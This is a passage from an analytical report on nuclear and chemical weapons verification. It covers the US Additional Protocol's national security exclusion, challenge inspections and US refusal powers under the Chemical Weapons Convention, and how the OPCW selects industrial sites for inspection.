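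In April 2002 the American ambassador to the IAEA, Kenneth Brill, told the agency's director general in a letter how the United States would apply the protocol. It would make "full and repeated use" of its national security provisions and might exclude some activities at civil nuclear locations. It would not allow inspectors to take location-specific samples at any current or former weapons production site. It expected the IAEA to seek access mainly to improve the agency's methods for use in non-nuclear-weapon states. The administration didn't ask for a reply and received none, and Senate staff who later visited Vienna found no sign that the agency objected.

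Managed access is a separate and narrower protection. Under Article 7, any state with the full protocol can use it to protect trade secrets, safety, physical security or information that could help others build weapons. The host must still let the IAEA do what it needs to provide credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear activity. Article 1.c also lets the United States manage access for reasons of national security. In exceptional cases, the United States can let only individual inspectors into part of a location.

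Managed access limits what inspectors see during a visit, while the national security exclusion lets the United States refuse the visit altogether or leave a location off its declaration so that inspectors never learn of it.

### From signature to entry into force

President Bush sent the protocol to the Senate in May 2002. In March 2004 the Foreign Relations Committee approved it 19 to 0, with two conditions and eight understandings. The conditions required the president to certify that, within 180 days of ratification, the government would have rules for using the exclusion and managed access, would have trained staff at sensitive locations, and would have finished assessing what inspectors might learn there. One understanding made the Brill letter a guide to how the protocol would work.

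Another understanding gave Congress 60 days to block the addition of a location to the declaration on national security grounds. The government also had to tell Congress when it removed a location for such reasons. The IAEA had no say over which locations the government left out.

The Defense and Energy Departments had carried out ten vulnerability assessments in 1999 and 2000, but the administration told senators it would have to revisit them because their assumptions were out of date. The Congressional Budget Office expected a typical Energy Department assessment to occupy about ten engineers for five days and cost $220,000. It estimated that the department would need about 50 assessments at its 35 sites, for a total of $11 million. The Defense Department planned to exclude all its own sites, but it wanted assessments of universities, factories and Energy Department laboratories that did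 military work.

The budget office estimated that American agencies would spend $20 million to $30 million on preparations and then $10 million to $15 million a year. That annual spending would be roughly 40 to 60 times the IAEA's extra inspection costs, which the office put at about $240,000 a year. Most of the American money was for protecting secrets, which suggests that even light inspection can burden a state with weapons laboratories. American spending is therefore a poor measure of how much other countries would learn.

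Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006. In the U.S. Code, the law's section *IAEA inspections and visits* requires government staff to accompany inspectors at all times and the president to repeat the security assessments at least every five years. It also bars inspectors who are nationals of countries that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism. Another section, *Application of national security exclusion to location-specific environmental sampling*, prohibits such sampling anywhere in the United States, with an exception. This goes further than the Brill letter, which ruled out sampling only where national security was at stake.

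The president issued an executive order on the protocol in February 2008, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the IAEA Safeguards Regime* (2008). The protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it.

### What the United States has declared

In 2004 the State Department estimated that about 1,775 American sites could come under the protocol, compared with 245 then eligible for ordinary inspection. About 1,000 of them were abandoned uranium mines, which inspectors would probably not visit. The others included reactors, universities and companies that made reactor parts.

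President Obama sent a draft of the first declaration to Congress on 5 May 2009, and the Government Printing Office accidentally put it online two days later. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), an investigation by Congress's audit office, describes the draft as a 266-page document with detailed information on civil nuclear sites and activities. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) counted hundreds of entries. Officials took the document down after a public controversy, although Obama had called the information "sensitive but not classified".

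*List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), quotes the auditors' conclusion that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. This is unsurprising, since several departments had already checked the list for secrets. IPFM argues that other countries should let the IAEA publish their lists too. None of the other four nuclear-weapon states had done so by 2017.

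The United States updates its declaration every year, but outsiders can't easily tell how often inspectors have used it. As with ordinary inspections, the IAEA publishes no figures for each country, and the NRC's guide describes how a visit would work but doesn't give the number of visits. In 2004 the administration told the Senate that an inspection under the protocol was very unlikely, while the budget office assumed that one extra commercial site would be inspected each month. Congress probably has a fuller record, because the 2006 law requires the president to pass on the IAEA's formal notices about its activities and findings under the protocol.

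### The weapon states' protocols compared

The nuclear-weapon states could choose which parts of the model to accept, so their protocols differ widely. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) examines the five texts article by article. The table adds Germany, which accepted the full model, and India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT.

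| State | In force | What it declares | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | April 2004 | Everything in the model | Full, with managed access |
| United States | January 2009 | Everything in the model, except what the government excludes | Full on paper, except where the government excludes it |
| United Kingdom | April 2004 | Mainly activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states | Limited |
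| France | April 2004 | Mainly activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states | Limited, with no wide-area sampling |
| Russia | October 2007 | Mainly activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states | None |
| China | March 2002 | Mainly activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states | None |
| India | July 2014 | Mainly nuclear exports | None |

The American protocol is the only one of the six weapon-state protocols that covers purely domestic civil work on a large scale. A British laboratory that works only with British partners generally has nothing to report, while a similar American laboratory must report its work unless the government excludes it. Britain would accept wide-area sampling only if it helped the IAEA detect secret activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

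Russia also has an exclusion clause, which covers anything that would jeopardise its security or its "national interest". The clause is broader than the American one, but it matters less because the Russian protocol gives inspectors no complementary access that Russia could refuse. Uribe and colleagues point out that much of the Russian and Chinese information repeats what their non-nuclear-weapon partners already report. The duplication still has some value, because if China reported sending equipment to a country that had not reported the project, the IAEA would have a reason to ask questions.

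These partial protocols also had a diplomatic purpose. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that the Board could not have approved the model in 1997 unless the weapon states had shown that they would accept some of its measures. The other governments evidently did not insist on equal measures, since China and Russia offered only measures connected with non-nuclear-weapon states.

### A laboratory beside a weapons site

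Suppose Germany and the United States each have a government-funded laboratory that studies uranium enrichment and has told the IAEA that it uses no nuclear material. The German laboratory is beside a conventional missile base, and the American one is inside a nuclear weapons production complex. A scientist at each laboratory then publishes an article that seems to describe a test with uranium.

The German laboratory is in the country's declaration because the protocol requires Germany to report such research. The IAEA first asks the government to explain the article, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of a visit. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agency gives at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, stating its reasons and what inspectors plan to do. Germany can cover commercially sensitive equipment. If it can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy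 the agency by other means without delay.

Inspectors then take samples from the benches and ventilation ducts. If they find enriched uranium, Germany has to explain where it came from. Kerr and Nikitin note that both the comprehensive agreement and the protocol permit access to military facilities, so the agency could also ask to take samples at the missile base. Germany could ask for managed access but could not exclude the base merely because it was military. If it refused, the director general could call for a special inspection, and the Board might have to decide what to do next.

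The American case could end much earlier. If the Energy Department had decided that a visit would reveal something about weapons work, it could have left the laboratory off the declaration. The IAEA might then have no official statement to compare with the article. It could still ask to visit, but under the *Complementary access* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, it gets access to an undeclared American location only if the government agrees.

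If the laboratory was on the declaration, the department could admit inspectors, manage their access or invoke the exclusion without giving a reason. Inspectors who got in could look around and examine records, but the Brill letter rules out samples because the laboratory is in a weapons complex. Even if they obtained a sample containing weapons-grade uranium, it would not prove a violation, because the United States may lawfully make such uranium in the next building.

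### More than it owed

The American government argues in its defence that the NPT required none of this. In the U.S. Code, the 2006 law's opening section, *Findings*, calls the protocol "completely voluntary". Brooks told senators that fewer states would have accepted their own protocols if the United States had not accepted a comprehensive one. Washington could then ask other countries to adopt the model without exempting American companies from its reporting rules.

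This argument is strongest for commerce. Peter Lichtenbaum of the Commerce Department testified that American companies had the same rights to protect confidential business information as companies elsewhere. An American manufacturer of centrifuge parts must therefore disclose roughly what a German one does, unless its work is connected to national security.

The effect on other countries is harder to establish. The Senate committee counted 39 protocols in force in March 2004. Rosenthal and colleagues counted 90 among NPT parties as of March 2009, two months after the American protocol took effect. Most of these states had therefore brought their protocols into force before the United States did. The American signature in 1998 may have influenced them, but some states with significant nuclear activities, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran, still had no protocol in force.

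Critics can reply that a state is not being verified if it alone decides what inspectors may not see and never has to explain why. The IAEA could not distinguish an honest use of Article 1.b from an attempt to hide something embarrassing, because both would look like a refusal or a missing entry on a list. The administration largely conceded this point in 2004, when it told the Senate that the protocol was not meant to let the IAEA check whether a weapon state's declaration was complete, since such a state would always have undeclared nuclear activities.

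The national security exclusion matters less for the NPT itself than it seems, because a hidden American weapons laboratory would not breach the treaty. But Congress overstated the protocol's reach when it claimed that American civil nuclear activities would be open to the same inspections as those in non-nuclear-weapon states. The government can exclude activities even at civil locations, and US law generally prohibits one of the IAEA's best methods of detection.

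The officials who use the exclusion decide how narrow it is. Brooks assured the Senate that it was "not a national inconvenience exemption", while Mark Esper of the Defense Department said that it allowed the United States to deny access "anytime, anyplace". The wording of Article 1.b supports Brooks's reading, since it covers only activities with direct national security significance, but no outsider can enforce that limit. When Germany can't admit inspectors to a laboratory, it must offer some other form of reassurance. The United States has no such duty when it invokes the exclusion, and adding one would have made the clause less one-sided.

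## Challenge inspections and the American right of refusal, 1984 to 1998

The IAEA accepted the American nuclear exclusion as part of an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no similar exclusion for any privileged class of states. The United States and Russia, which declared the largest stockpiles, have to list their weapons, destroy them and admit inspectors under the same rules as every other party. In 1998 Congress gave the president the power to refuse inspections, although the convention gives no government that power.

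### From "anywhere, any time" to managed access

The United States initially opposed a right of refusal. In 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that made challenge inspections mandatory. According to an article published by the U.S. Army, the draft called for unimpeded access to any location or facility that the inspected state's government controlled. The position became known as "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal". Limiting access to government-controlled sites favored the United States. The Soviet state owned its chemical industry, so nearly every Soviet plant would have been open to challenge, while privately owned American plants might not have been.

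In August 1987 the Soviet Union said it would accept mandatory challenge inspections. American officials then had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at secret American sites, as they did in the missile talks of the same period. More than five years after the 1984 draft, the United States still had no detailed position on how these inspections would work.

By 1991 the United States had dropped its original demand. According to a Federation of American Scientists chronology, the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan submitted a joint draft on challenge inspections on 15 July 1991, and Australia offered a compromise text for the whole treaty the following March. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation paper opposing ratification, credits the American retreat with speeding up the talks. The final text kept the right to challenge any site and gave the host no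 veto, but let the host delay access for several days and negotiate what inspectors would see.

### A challenge inspection hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the rights and duties, and Part X of the Verification Annex sets the timetable. The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. The request names the country to be inspected, the point of entry and the suspected violation. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and assembles a team, which cannot include nationals of either state.

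The council needs 31 of its 41 votes to stop a challenge inspection, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the record of a workshop of 28 experts. The threshold is based on all 41 members, so excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote makes the inspection harder to block. If the council does not meet within 12 hours, the inspection goes ahead.

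The table gives the deadlines for a site that the host has never declared.

| Hours after the team lands | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The host has received the request and the site's location |
| 12 | The host has started recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 | The host has taken the team to the perimeter |
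| 108 | The host has given access inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection has ended, 84 hours after the latest permitted access, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The requested perimeter must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. If the host objects, it can propose only a larger perimeter that encloses the whole requested area. A larger perimeter keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings in the first few days and gives a violator more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's perimeter becomes final, but the host must still give access to the area inside the requested one.

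Inspectors at the perimeter log and photograph departing traffic. They can take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide, and can check departing vehicles under managed access, but they cannot search people or private cars. According to Tucker's workshop record, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change in one trial at a chemical plant, and the inspectors had to concentrate on tankers and trucks carrying drums. Someone could therefore have taken incriminating papers out in a private car.

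After a briefing on the site, the team negotiates access to particular buildings. A host given the minimum notice can have five days before anyone enters, enough to move papers and perhaps munitions. Moving large items becomes riskier once inspectors are watching the exits, and chemical residues are harder to remove. The US Defense Department regarded delaying access for 108 hours as an absolute right. Others disputed this, with some reason, since the annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires access "as soon as possible" and treats 108 hours as the limit.

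The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to remove secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. All parties receive the final version. The council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost of the inspection.

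### Why the host cannot refuse

Under Article IX, each party "shall permit" the OPCW to conduct a challenge inspection, and only the council can stop one. The same article lets the host refuse the observer whom the accusing state may send, provided that the final report records the refusal. The drafters therefore knew how to write a right of refusal, but they did not write one for the inspection itself.

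The annex lets a government take whatever measures it needs to protect national security, but it grants that right "under managed access". The right therefore covers what inspectors see during a visit and is not a ground for refusing one. The host must also offer other evidence in place of whatever it withholds. A further clause requires the greatest access that the host's constitutional rules on property and searches allow. This could help a company that demands a search warrant, but it offers little to a government that wants to keep inspectors out of its own military base.

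British experience suggests that governments seldom need to refuse. John Walker of the Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that Britain had held trial inspections at its own government sites, mainly to find ways of protecting secrets. He reported that the host could provide some form of access to even the most sensitive buildings.

### What Congress added

The Senate approved ratification by 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention took effect. The Senate and the White House had agreed on 28 conditions (Congressional Research Service, 2002). One barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States, and another dealt with search warrants. The Senate Judiciary Committee then amended the bill implementing the treaty to give the president the power to refuse an inspection.

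The Senate passed this bill unanimously in May 1997. Supporters of the convention who disliked the new provisions hoped to change them when the House and Senate reconciled their versions, but never got the chance. The House attached the bill to sanctions over missile sales to Iran, which President Clinton vetoed in June 1998 for reasons unrelated to chemical weapons. In October Congress put the same text into a large spending act, which Clinton signed.

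Section 307, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, lets the president "deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if the president determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". It covers routine inspections as well as challenges, and does not require the government to offer other evidence of compliance. The threshold is low, since almost any visit to a secret site may pose some threat. A refusal must be consistent with "the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", which presumably rules out refusing an inspection in order to hide such weapons, but the president makes that judgement too. Section 306 makes it unlawful for anyone else to wilfully obstruct an authorised inspection.

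Under section 305 of the U.S. Code, a site's owner can withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". For a challenge inspection, the government must then get a warrant by persuading a judge that there is probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. If a site has three owners and all refuse, it needs three warrants. The convention requires less of the accuser, which must give the information behind its concern but need not meet a criminal standard. Section 304 also prohibits sending any sample collected in an inspection in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

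Supporters of these provisions distrusted the inspections. One opponent of the convention, quoted in the Congressional Record, objected to a "security-compromising, and quite possibly unconstitutional inspection regime". According to the Acronym Institute, Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had voted against ratification, said in May 1997 that the legislation had to protect the rights of American citizens. The Clinton administration was less enthusiastic. In the 2001 assessment *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker says that the administration accepted the exemptions as part of a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification, and then played down their effects.

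Arms control specialists opposed the exemptions. In "Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban", published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in early 1998, Amy Smithson argued that the power to refuse inspections directly contradicted what the United States had just promised. She added that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's inspection rules. The organisations with the most secrets to protect had therefore been ready to rely on managed access. Smithson expected other countries to copy the exemptions and use them against American requests.

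### Whether the provisions are lawful

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change one of the treaty's terms for itself. Article XXII of the convention prohibits all reservations to the articles, but prohibits reservations to the annexes only if they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The duty to permit challenge inspections is in Article IX, so the United States could not have used a reservation to keep a right to refuse them.

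Congress enacted Section 307 as domestic law 18 months after ratification, so it is not formally a reservation. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a state cannot use its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but the rule also binds states as customary law. American courts generally apply a later statute over an earlier treaty. A president who refused a challenge inspection could therefore act lawfully under American law and still breach the Chemical Weapons Convention.

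The rule on samples is easier to defend. The sampling provisions are in the Verification Annex, which permits some reservations, and the United States made the restriction a condition of its ratification. The annex lets inspectors send samples to OPCW-approved laboratories, which the Director-General selects. If the Director-General chose American laboratories, no conflict would arise, although tests done in the accused country might not reassure the accuser. If the Director-General insisted on a foreign laboratory, the dispute would be over whether the American condition was compatible with the convention's purpose. Smithson thought that inspectors would rarely need outside analysis, because they bring their own equipment, but that it could be crucial in a disputed case.

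Under section 307 the president "may" deny a request, so the section alone does not put the United States in breach. A president can honour the convention by never using it, and there is no public record of a refusal. The United States would be in breach if a president refused an inspection that the council had allowed to proceed. Section 304 leaves no such discretion, because it forbids every transfer abroad. In 2001 Tucker proposed that President George W. Bush promise not to use section 307 while in office. That would have removed much of the problem without a vote in Congress, though it would not have bound the next president.

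### India's version

Tucker also reported that India and Russia had begun to copy the American exemptions, though he gave no details about Russia. The Government of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) lets the central government deny an inspection of a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility" if it considers the inspection contrary to India's national security or economic interests. Most of the act, including this section, took effect in July 2005.

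The Indian power can be used on broader grounds than section 307, including economic interests, but it covers fewer kinds of places. According to the copy of the act published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, it does not cover, for example, plants that can make less than a tonne of the relevant chemicals. It would not cover an ordinary air base either. A government that used the section to protect a suspected secret factory would come close to admitting the factory's purpose.

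The official explanation printed with the Indian act calls the convention "non-discriminatory" and mentions short-notice challenge inspections, but not the power to deny them. Neither the explanation nor the section refers to American law. India passed its act less than two years after section 307, so American influence is likely, but the only evidence is the timing and the similarity between the two laws. India is also the only clear case. Smithson's prediction that other countries would use such exemptions against American requests is untested because the United States has never requested a challenge inspection.

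### Why no state has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, despite accusations of violations. American intelligence officials told Congress that Iran held several thousand tonnes of chemical agents, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at its Guantanamo Bay base. In January 2002 John Bolton, the American official responsible for arms control, called challenge inspections "a flexible and indispensable tool", but the United States did not request one.

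Tucker suggested that the United States was reluctant to reveal its intelligence on Iran, or feared that Iran would respond by requesting an inspection on American territory. Section 307 adds to the second concern. If a president used it to block Iran's request, the United States would have little basis to object if Iran blocked an American one. But the law does not explain why the more than 180 other parties have not requested an inspection either.

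China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia have also tried to make requests harder by arguing that a state must first exhaust every form of consultation. Article IX contradicts them, saying that states "should, whenever possible" try to resolve doubts by consulting each other, "without prejudice to the right" to request an inspection. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds the European Union's point that negotiators deliberately weakened an earlier draft, which said that states "shall" make every effort. An accuser would still have to expect this argument from several powerful states at once.

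Logistics might also discourage governments from requesting an inspection. In a scenario from Tucker's workshop, inspecting a 700-acre chemical complex required 30 inspectors, but each airline flying there had only ten free seats per flight. In a real exercise in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. These problems could spoil an inspection, but governments that wanted one could have paid for aircraft and interpreters.

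Syria is the best test of the explanations, because suspicion was so strong. It joined the convention in September 2013 and declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical weapons, but chemical attacks continued. Researchers whom Greengarden cites documented at least 336 attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to Bashar al-Assad's government. In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites they linked to the weapons programme, firing 76 missiles at one, the Barzah research centre near Damascus.

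Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They evidently had enough information to locate the buildings. They could have made their case without revealing much intelligence, because there were videos and other public evidence of the attacks. They also had enough votes, since 11 council members can stop the council from blocking an inspection, and at least 12 had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes.

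OPCW inspectors were already visiting Barzah under a special decision of the council. In two visits in 2017, they found no listed chemicals and nothing inconsistent with the convention. But Syria was first notified more than five weeks before the first visit, and the team did not inspect every area. A challenge inspection would have shortened the warning to days and put inspectors at the exits.

A challenge inspection at Barzah might have found nothing. Greengarden thinks the most likely chemical there was chlorine, which has many legitimate uses. Chlorine is not on the convention's lists, so Syria could have used managed access to keep it out of the sample analysis. A report of no violation would have helped Syria and its ally Russia dismiss the accusations. Syria might also have broken the convention by refusing to cooperate, leaving inspectors unable to enter.

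Greengarden's answer to the risk of retaliation is also doubtful. He expects the council to reject a Syrian request against the United States as frivolous, but that would take 31 votes, the same as rejecting an American request, so 11 members could block the rejection of either. The president would then have had to admit inspectors or use section 307. Bombing Barzah carried other dangers, but it did not expose any American site to inspection. No state had requested a challenge inspection in Syria by the time Assad's government fell in December 2024.

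## Who has received chemical weapons inspections, 1997 to today

No state has received a challenge inspection, so the burden of the Chemical Weapons Convention has come from routine inspections and, in Syria, special missions. The United States and Russia bore the heaviest routine burden because they owned most of the weapons. Since they destroyed their stockpiles, inspectors have mainly visited chemical plants, and the countries with the largest chemical industries receive the most visits.

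### Possessor states

Eight states declared chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student conference, puts the declared total at 72,304 tonnes. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes (55 per cent), the United States about 27,800 (38 per cent), and the other six states about 6 per cent combined.

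The convention requires inspectors to be present throughout the destruction of these weapons and to monitor it with instruments, so a plant that ran all year had inspectors on site for 365 days. The OPCW planned 241 inspections of the chemical industry worldwide in 2015. Even if all of them had lasted as long as the rules allow, they would have taken a total of roughly 360 days on site, about the same as a single destruction plant running all year. The United States destroyed its weapons at nine sites and Russia at seven, though not all of these operated at the same time.

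The United States and Russia, the two largest possessors of chemical weapons, both missed their deadlines for destroying them. The convention gave possessors until April 2007, with a possible extension to April 2012, and both countries received the full extension. In December 2011, the members voted 101 to one, with Iran opposed, to require any state that missed the final date to finish as soon as possible, set a planned completion date, report regularly on its progress and receive visits from Executive Council delegations. When the extension ran out, the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stockpile and Russia just over 60 per cent. Libya also missed the final date, and none of these states faced a penalty. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

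The members probably would not have punished the two countries that held 94 per cent of the weapons, but Libya benefited from the same decision, and all three had declared their remaining stocks and kept them open to inspectors. By contrast, the members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021 because it had repeatedly failed to meet its obligations. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) reports that the Assad government had deliberately left important parts of its programme undeclared. After that government fell, inspectors visited 19 Syrian sites during 2025, including 15 suspected locations that Syria had never declared.

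Verification at former weapons sites costs little now that the declared stockpiles have been destroyed. In its 2026 budget, the OPCW (2025) expected states to reimburse about €248,000 for this work, less than 1 per cent of the €33.2 million set aside for verification.

### Four kinds of industrial site

The convention divides chemicals that industry may legally make into three lists, called schedules, and a large residual category. The rules in the table come from *Verification*, a guide from India's national authority (NACWC). The 2015 plan comes from *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), an OPCW presentation for diplomats.

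| Category | What it covers | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Planned for 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents and similar chemicals with very few peaceful uses | 24 hours | Set for each facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with legitimate small-scale uses | 48 hours | 96 hours | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in large quantities | 120 hours | 24 hours | 19 |
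| Other chemical production facilities | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | 169 |

The "other" sites make ordinary products, but some have equipment that could also make chemical weapons. States must report plants at a lower threshold of 30 tonnes if their products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard agent contains sulphur.

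An inspection of such a site resembles an audit. The company gives a briefing and a tour, which NACWC says should take no more than three hours. Inspectors then check that the quantities in the production, purchase and sales records balance, and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They sometimes also take samples, as they did at one British plant in 2025.

Inspectors seldom visit most plants. For 2015, the OPCW planned 169 visits among 4,278 inspectable "other chemical production facilities", a rate of about one visit per site every 25 years.

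### What countries report

The OPCW publishes regional totals for these visits, but its performance reports show individual countries only as unnamed points on a chart, so comparisons depend on what governments publish. India and Britain both give yearly figures by category. The British figures come from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

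| Period | India, all industry visits | India, "other" sites only | Britain, all industry visits | Britain, "other" sites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 2000–2007 | 44 | 7 | 46 | 15 |
| 2008–2011 | 68 | 34 | 27 | 18 |
| 2012–2019 | 190 | 132 | 60 | 43 |
| 2020–2023 | 61 | 35 | 13 | 8 |
| Total | 369 | 208 | 159 | 84 |

India received at most six industry inspections a year until 2005. The number rose to 12 in 2006 and peaked at 27 in 2013. It was 24 or 25 in most of the following years until the pandemic, about a tenth of the world total. By 2022 it had recovered to 22. The running total was 383 by 18 June 2024.

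Britain's industry figures leave out 55 weapons-related visits, about a quarter of all the inspections it received from 1997 to 2025. Inspectors went 30 times to former weapons production facilities, which they stopped checking in 2014, and 25 times to the site where Britain stores and destroys the old munitions it still finds. Paperwork affects many more businesses than inspections do. In 2025 Britain's national authority collected information from about 350 organisations, while the country had five inspections of all kinds.

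China had received 710 inspections by March 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. This total is not comparable with India's 383 because it appears to cover visits of every kind. Japan abandoned large numbers of chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and inspectors verify their recovery and destruction. Japan has to pay for the work because it abandoned the munitions.

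The convention's annual limits make it possible to estimate how many of the 710 visits were unrelated to industry. A country can receive at most 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 and "other" sites combined, or 340 in China from 2008 to 2024. If China also received twice as many Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 inspections as India (about 230), and as many early visits to the remaining sites (26), more than 100 inspections would be left over, most of them presumably at abandoned or former weapons sites. The true number is probably higher, since the pandemic kept inspectors from reaching the limit in some years.

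The United States, Germany and Japan all have the same limit of 20 inspections, which does not cover Schedule 2 plants or weapons sites. Since the largest chemical producers all reach that limit, differences in how many inspections they receive must come mostly from those plants and sites.

### How the OPCW chooses a plant

The convention requires the OPCW to select "other" sites at random, weighted by three factors: equitable geographical distribution, what the organisation knows about each site, and proposals from member states. It does not set the weight of each factor, and members have argued about the weights since inspections of these sites began in 2000.

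From 2002 to 2007 the OPCW chose plants to inspect by drawing a country and then a plant within it. Every country with inspectable sites had the same chance in the first draw, however large its industry. Sengupta and Hassan's *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes several proposals to replace this method. In 2004 the United States and Switzerland suggested letting governments award points to sites they wanted inspected. In 2005 a Dutch diplomat leading the talks proposed a single draw, also with points from governments. Members could not agree on how to use these points, which might have let countries direct inspectors to their rivals' factories.

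In 2007 the Director-General introduced an interim method without nominations, and the OPCW has used versions of it since January 2008. The method uses one draw from all the sites. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) explains the two calculations behind each site's chance of selection. The first gives a country geographical points equal to one plus half the square root of its number of sites. The second uses the same formula but replaces the number of sites with the sum of their relevance scores. The OPCW then averages each country's shares of the world totals for the two kinds of points.

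The relevance score measures how suitable a plant would be for making weapons. It multiplies several factors, including the type of product, the production volume and the time since the last inspection. A plant whose product contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine gets seven times the score of an otherwise identical plant. A site with one such plant can score up to 147, while a site with one small, ordinary plant may score 1. The calculation does not include a country's politics or past behaviour.

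Suppose that the OPCW has six inspections to divide between a country with 10 sites and one with 1,000, and that every site has a relevance score of 20. Under the current method, the small country gets 2.58 geographical points and the large one 16.81, or 13 and 87 per cent of the total. Their relevance points are 8.07 and 71.71, or 10 and 90 per cent. Averaging the two percentages gives the small country about 12 per cent of the inspections.

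| Method | Expected visits, 10 sites | Chance per site | Expected visits, 1,000 sites | Chance per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each country (2002–2007) | 3 | 30% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Square-root formula (since 2008) | 0.7 | 7% | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| Strictly by number of sites (never used) | 0.06 | 0.6% | 5.94 | 0.6% |

The change moved most of the inspections to the larger country, but a plant in the smaller one is still about 13 times as likely to be inspected, down from 100 times before 2008.

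The Indian and British records show the same shift. Britain received about twice as many inspections of "other" sites as India from 2000 to 2007, although India's industry was probably larger. From 2012 to 2019, India received three times as many as Britain.

The convention also caps inspections of Schedule 3 and "other" sites at three a year plus 5 per cent of the country's total number of such sites, up to a maximum of 20. The small country in the example could receive three inspections a year, equal to 30 per cent of its sites, while the large one could receive 20, equal to 2 per cent. A country reaches the maximum at 340 sites, and building more does not increase the number of inspections it can receive.

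### Risk or geographical balance

A further change in 2012 was meant to send inspectors to more relevant plants. The OPCW now sorts each country's uninspected plants into three groups by relevance score. It carries out 85 per cent of first-time inspections at plants in the top groups, 10 per cent in the middle groups and 5 per cent in the bottom groups, and sets aside some visits for plants it has already inspected.

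According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022), high-relevance sites made up 22 per cent of inspectable sites but 37 per cent of the inspections planned for 2021. Within the top group, however, the relevance score made little difference. Low-relevance sites were 14 per cent of that group and received 24 per cent of its inspections. This is probably because the OPCW ranks plants within each country, so the top third goes into the top group even in a country with only simple factories.

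Ranking all plants worldwide would target risk more accurately, but some countries would then rarely be inspected. Members agreed in 2011 that at least half of the countries with inspectable industry, and preferably 60 per cent, should receive at least one inspection a year. The 2021 plan covered 44 of 79 countries, or 56 per cent.

Governments also disagree about what counts as risk. China and many non-aligned states, including India, have tended to rank it by category of chemical, with Schedule 1 at the top and the "other" sites at the bottom. Western governments have been more concerned about the "other" sites, because a modern plant that makes many products in small batches can switch between them quickly. Both views have merit, but they also suit the countries that hold them. A ranking by category would mean fewer inspections for countries with hundreds of general chemical plants, and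 more than half of India's inspections have been at such plants.

As a more neutral test, Sengupta and Hassan ask which formula would catch violations in the most countries if every inspection were equally likely to find one. In one of their calculations, the equal-chance method would expose 0.949 countries on average, the current geographical formula 0.978 and the best possible formula 0.982. The current formula is therefore close to the best on this measure, and the old one was not much worse. But assuming equal chances ignores the main reason for targeting, which is that some plants are much better suited to making weapons than others. The OPCW had also found no violations in its first 521 inspections of "other" sites, so the true chance of finding one is unknown.

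### The dispute over 241 inspections

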